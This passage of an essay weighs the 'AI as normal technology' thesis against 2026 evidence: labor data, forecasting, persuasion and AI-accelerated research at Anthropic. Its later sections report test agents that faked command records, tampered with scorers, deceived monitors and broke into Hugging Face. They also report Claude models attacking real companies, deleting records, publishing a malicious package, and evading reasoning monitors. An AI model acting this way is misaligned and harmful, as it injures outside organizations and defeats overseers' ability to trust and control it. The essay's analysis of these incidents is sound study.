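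AI is unlikely to explain the start of that decline. GPT-4 was a month old in April 2023, and sixteen months later workers used AI in at most 3.5% of work hours. Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen. Expectations about AI could still have contributed, since a manager who thinks AI will soon do junior work may stop hiring juniors before it can. If better data showed that AI caused most of the gap, that would be a serious problem for a thesis that expects decades of adjustment. For now, the programming studies are stronger evidence, and they support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organizations absorb a new ability more slowly than individuals do.

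### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because good human teams are already close to the maximum accuracy that the randomness of events allows.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites Forecasting Research Institute figures comparing language models with people. The models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. The institute projected, by extending the trend in a straight line, that models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. The writer concludes that events are already falsifying the normal technology view's prediction.

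Those figures don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which allows a model to tie with superforecasters. If they are right about a limit, the models' progress should flatten out at about the level of the best people. If it continues at the same rate beyond that level, the limit applied only to humans. Testing their claim therefore requires results from after the models draw level.

Those results may take a while to become clear. If a machine correctly gives every event a 70% chance and the best human team says 60%, the machine's average score is better by only 0.01, while luck shifts the difference on any one question by about 0.09. The machine's lead would be twice the chance error only after roughly 340 unrelated questions. Contests can ask that many small questions in a year, but national elections are too infrequent to provide that many.

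The room for better forecasting also depends on the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports are hard to predict by design, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched and viewers interested. Political parties have a similar effect on elections when they adjust their platforms until the race is close, but nobody balances the sides before a war.

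People's record of predicting AI progress doesn't suggest that they are near any limit on forecasting accuracy. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters put the chance of an AI earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. The philosopher Dan Williams uses this case in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) to argue that those who expected fast progress have the better forecasting record. This is a single question, and not a geopolitical one, but such a large error on a subject the forecasters had studied is hard to attribute to chance.

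### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction depends mainly on the qualifier "against their own self-interest".

The best test so far is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. AI out-persuaded debate champions, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The debaters and canvassers were trained, as the prediction requires.

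A threefold margin over professionals doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which came with the view that skilled humans are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. They can still object, as they did about earlier experiments involving charity, that donors may be glad to give, and a donation to a good cause doesn't show that AI could talk somebody into a ruinous investment. But to keep their prediction, they would have to explain why people's resistance to harmful requests should hold up when their resistance to harmless ones did not. It may hold up, since people are more careful when a stranger asks for their savings, but nobody has shown that it does.

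Researchers can't ethically run the decisive experiment, so critics look to real cases. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions several suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a man whose chatbot companion may have encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These grave cases are a reason to demand better safeguards, but they can't show that AI is more persuasive than trained people, because there is no comparison group and human manipulators have done the same things.

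The prediction also compares AI and human persuasion one conversation at a time, but much of the danger comes from how many conversations a program can hold. If a con artist talks to 20 people a day and fools one in 50, a program that is half as convincing but talks to 100,000 people a day fools 1,000 of them. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasive skill, banks and email providers would still need far stronger defenses than they have now, which is the kind of defense the two recommend.

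### AI research that speeds up AI research

All of this concerns AI's effect on people outside the laboratories. The AI Futures Project argued in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most important effect could come before those people adopt AI. An AI company can use its own models to write code, run experiments and design the next models without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to change their habits.

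Anthropic released the most detailed public figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully on its own, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

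IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, with "leads" just below the top. Because Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's own role, the large change over six months is more credible than the exact percentage, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

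The share of the work that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also halved the time for the collaborative work, about 64% of the total, research would go 1/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4, times as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. It also implies that research can never go more than ten times as fast if people have to do the last tenth at the old pace.

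METR measured the speed more directly. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year.

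The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmarks also applies, because most of the measured tasks have clear right answers, and a model can improve quickly at tasks that are easy to score without improving as quickly at the rest.

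Still, METR is a fairly demanding judge. In May, METR (2026) had rejected Anthropic's earlier case about such risks, partly because a small survey of its staff was weak evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration. Mowshowitz had expected it, and thinks the people who were surprised had paid too little attention.

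Anthropic's public statements were a little more reassuring than its private ones. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version of that report, Anthropic put the speed-up at just under two times but added that it might plausibly be more, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it matters because outsiders couldn't see how close the figure was to two until an independent reviewer gained access.

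Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself depends on two opposing effects. Better models do more of the research, but the easy discoveries go first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. In July, METR staff wrote about a new economic model of this balance. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, the doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 months and so on, and an unlimited number of them would fit into less than eight years. In practice, something such as the supply of chips would interrupt the series. If each doubling instead takes 15% longer than the one before, the doublings take 12, 13.8, 15.9 months and so on, and AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly. A single speedup, such as Anthropic's doubled pace, is compatible with either series.

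The missing ability is judgment about what to work on. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals in engineering and research. The gap is narrowing for small decisions. In a test described by The Next Web, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and it matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing a project is much harder than choosing the next step, and the models that Epoch AI asked to invent a new training method got only 15% of the way to the human one.

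Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Straightforward extrapolation has worked well in AI lately, but the first tasks Claude took over were presumably the ones that suited it best, and by Amdahl's law the remaining tasks limit overall speed more as the others get faster.

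The AI Futures Project was right that a laboratory can speed itself up without waiting for the rest of the economy. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in about six months, while electric motors took decades to overtake steam engines in American factories. Conditions at Anthropic are also about as favorable to this technology as they could be, because its staff are experts, no regulator has to approve each use, and computers can check much of the work. Anthropic's figures are consistent with Narayanan's point that even self-improving AI would still need customers and permits. But they also show that the event he has since named as a possible exception to his framework has become considerably more likely.

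### A word that offends both sides

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI may spread slowly but argues that this doesn't make it normal. According to the paper, every earlier general-purpose technology gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI also does the thinking, so a history of gradual change can't rule out something new. This is a fair objection to putting AI in the same class as electricity. But putting AI in a class of its own doesn't help predict how fast anything will happen, and the paper concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be "closer to right than wrong" about the labor market of 2035.

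The post makes a stronger case against Narayanan and Kapoor's choice to compare AI with people who use AI. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best program playing alone. By the post's account, the person had stopped contributing around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception that depends on speed. The post's counterexamples, which don't depend on speed, are mathematical proofs and protein structure prediction, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof shows that people can still contribute to mathematics, but it doesn't show how long that will last.

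Its writer also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss engineered diseases. A person who used AI to design one would not need a rogue AI or a reorganized economy, and a single success could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that slow diffusion is least reassuring about this risk.

Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, criticizes the idea from the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk in a California State University series, she asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil* and "normal". She doubts that AI started working as advertised, and suspects that people just got used to the false claims. To her, "normal" implies that technology moves in one inevitable direction, which people call progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that seemingly neutral engineers serve the interests of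 owners and government agencies because they pay for the work. She thinks people have a choice, and that stories of doom and abundance both imply they don't.

Watters is wrong if she means that AI still can't do what its makers advertise, at least in mathematics and programming. She admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines the future. But she has noticed that calling a technology "normal" makes how to manage it the obvious question, and people may never ask whether a particular school or office should have it at all. Vinsel's account leaves more room for refusal, because in it people put things that don't work for them in the garage.

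Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that middle ground with the *AI 2027* team was hard to find because the two sides have different views of how technology changes society. That November, they published a joint statement with members of that team in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any mental work that people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Both sides want companies to be more open and governments to watch for a secret takeoff in AI research. The statement shifts their disagreement from worldviews to the narrower question of whether that kind of AI is near, and METR's measurements bear directly on that question.

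Williams counts Narayanan among what he calls responsible skeptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly and don't dismiss it as a parrot or autocomplete, but doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. Williams largely shares those doubts, since such large, fast changes have hardly ever happened. But he thinks none of the skeptics' arguments is decisive, and that the best ones concern only speed and scale. Those arguments suggest that people who expect superintelligence expect it too soon, but these people could still be right about the direction AI is heading.

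Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate makes the tasks about three times as long, and the faster rate makes them about eight to sixteen times as long. A government has time to try a rule, see what goes wrong and fix it if progress follows the slower rate, but at the faster rate the systems it wrote the rule for may be obsolete before the rule takes effect.

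## The security incidents of 2026 and the question of agency

People who call a language model a parrot usually mean that it has no intentions behind its words. Autocomplete has no goals either, since it only continues what somebody has begun to type, and that person can ignore the suggestion. A normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, is a tool that people control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' live computer systems during tests, although nobody had told the agents to attack those organizations. Investigators published a detailed record of the agents' actions and much of their written reasoning, which readers can compare with these metaphors.

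### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

In the second week of July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had its own sealed environment and had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof of success. The rules allowed it to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

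ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no permitted solution. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them started leaving messages in a software store that the agents shared. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days.

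Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have handed it in and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up, by tampering with the target programs, the scorer or their own records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to ruin their own chances of passing in experiments that might reveal something about the scorer.

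The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the other agents. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

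According to OpenAI's report, between July 11 and 13 agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level control of a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement.

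OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May, during training, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began doing the same, and later that month an OpenAI team saw them using the notes and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the improvised message board, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed the tests two days later.

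### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Claude internet access.

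Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with a similar name. It recognized that the company was real but continued, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's systems, then stopped when it realized that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

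In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

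In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

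Some of the evidence for bias is weaker than it looks. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident, without the context, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. But nobody had told the copies that they were in a simulation. A model that had been told this might reasonably start at odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a simulation. One sign that is ten times likelier on the real internet would cut the odds to 10 to 1, a second would make them even, and a third would favor the real internet by 10 to 1. Good simulations also contain realistic details, so each sign may be weaker evidence than this example assumes.

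In a second experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the text to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it kept attacking about as much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief that the systems weren't real had been the whole cause, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

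### The case that this was bad engineering

Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the OpenAI tests reckless and negligent in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He points out that millions of programmers use agents every day with few problems. In his account, OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many agents into a poorly contained environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the highway, hoping one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He thinks the companies take such risks because they believe they are racing to build superintelligence, which he says they have no idea how to do. He expects near-term harm to be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

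California made a similar argument in court. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and that its conduct was a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR) and said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

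Much of the record supports Newport and Bonta. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a shared store, set them tasks with no permitted solution, and restarted the tests after a serious break-in. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if its partner's test environments had been isolated as intended.

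But bad engineering is only part of the explanation. OpenAI had a barrier between the agents and the internet, but the agents got through it by finding a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. Newport's comparison with cars doesn't account for this, because a car that crashes has failed at driving, whereas these agents succeeded at a long series of difficult steps that nobody had told them to take.

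Anthropic also compared several models by running them in the same simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The gap of 50 percentage points is more informative, and it suggests that what happens when containment fails depends a good deal on the model.

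Bonta's complaint describes models that "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors". His case needs both this description and his refusal to blame machines, though the two may seem to conflict. If the models were inert tools, an attack that no employee had ordered would look like an unforeseeable accident. The attack was foreseeable largely because OpenAI had already seen its agents evade restrictions to finish their tasks. The law has long treated dogs in much the same way. An owner who knew that a dog tended to bite is usually liable, even though the dog decides for itself whom to bite.

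### The case that the agents had goals

The agents' false belief about the scorer is the best evidence that they pursued a goal. The test did not reward the days of work they put into disguising a flag, since a plain one would have passed. Their behavior makes sense only given what they believed and what they were trying to achieve. They also chose their own means, including some that the rules forbade.

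The message board is also awkward for Bender's claim that human readers supply the meaning of machine text, because the board's readers were other agents. When one posted an assignment, another often carried it out without any person interpreting it. A defender could reply that ants coordinate by scent trails without communicative intent. This position is consistent, but it implies that a large group of agents can organize an attack without communicative intent.

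The evidence from these incidents is limited. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise, and OpenAI calls its agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. An OpenAI researcher noted that developers had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so the agents that sacrificed their own chances for the group may not have acquired a new goal. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate how training had produced the behavior.

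Their evidence about motives also depends partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read most of the more than one thousand very long transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. This affects the accounts of impressive teamwork, which rely partly on its judgment, but not the message count.

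### Talking about goals without claiming an inner life

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a standard account of when it makes sense to say that something has goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics, as when working out where a dropped stone will land. Taking the design stance means relying on what the thing is built to do, so one can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring then without knowing how it works. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given what it believes and wants.

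Someone playing a chess program has little choice but to take the intentional stance. Tracing the electronics would take far too long, and knowing that the program is designed to play chess doesn't reveal its next move. It works well to assume that the program wants to win and can see a fork coming. Dennett also explained why the stance doesn't apply to everything. One could say that a lectern stays put because it thinks it already has the best spot in the world, but this would predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from its weight.

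Unlike the lectern, the agents pass this test. If they wanted a passing score and thought that the scorer would read the record of their commands but not their written reasoning, one would expect them to tamper with the record and leave the reasoning alone. Wijk and colleagues found this pattern. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% had faked the output of some commands, all in small tests. They planned the deception openly in their reasoning.

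The stance also helps decide what to fix. Opus 4.7 appears to have wanted to finish the exercise and assumed that the real company was part of it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. Mythos 5 hardly responded to signs that the systems were real, so it needed different training.

Dennett thought that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and in great detail. Many philosophers think this standard is too weak, since even a thermostat can be said to want the room at 20 degrees. But people can use Dennett's method of prediction without accepting his theory of belief.

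Shalizi wrote that language models lack even the sort of goal that a thermostat has. That is plausible for a model on its own, which has no particular goal until somebody gives it a task. The same model can write a sonnet in the next session. But the claim is wrong about a model running in a loop with tools and a task, which keeps trying new approaches after the first ones fail. Some of this persistence also comes from training. In its lessons from the incident, OpenAI describes persistence as a valuable trait that can make misaligned behavior worse.

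A more recent account avoids attributing beliefs to the model itself. In *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and two co-authors describe a chatbot as a system that plays characters. Its training text includes many kinds of people, so it can continue a conversation as whichever character the text so far suggests. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object but has not settled on one. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers, such as a pencil. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name another object that fits, such as a candle.

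Role play explains some odd features of the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, yet they became organizers, recruiters, volunteers and, in one case, a conscientious objector, depending on each agent's situation and on chance. One reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD!", as a character in a thriller might. Role play may also explain why Claude, cast as an attacker in a made-up scenario, kept treating the real world as part of the story.

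Role play explains the persistence less well. Shanahan and his co-authors were writing about chatbots trained mainly on human text, before reinforcement learning on long tasks became common. The boat program that circled for points was also persistent, and it had no character to play. The persistence of agents probably comes more from rewards, though their manner may come largely from stories.

Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under serious threat. Similarly, the harm to the security company whose database Claude entered hardly depends on whether Claude was only playing a part.

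### Which image loses most

These events weaken the autocomplete metaphor most. Autocomplete suggests a next word and waits for someone to accept it, whereas each of Claude's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, with no person taking a turn between its actions. The agents worked by next-token probabilities throughout, but anyone who expected them to do only what usually comes next would have had no reason to look for a message board. The events weaken the stochastic parrot metaphor less, because Bender's claim is about meaning, not goals.

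The incidents do less damage to the idea of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expected owners to shut down a misbehaving system long before it could do serious harm, but OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its network. Still, their advice on limited access, monitoring and circuit breakers covers much of what was missing. OpenAI says that the controls it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. An AI agent can do things people did not direct and still be a technology they are able to control.

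Newport shows that someone can dismiss superintelligence, treat agents as a common technology and still be alarmed. People who deny that AI systems have any will have a further reason for caution. Shame or fear of prison may stop a person who is tempted to break into a company's servers. If an AI system can feel neither, its restraint has to come from training and outside barriers.

Those barriers can't depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing in the attack was real.
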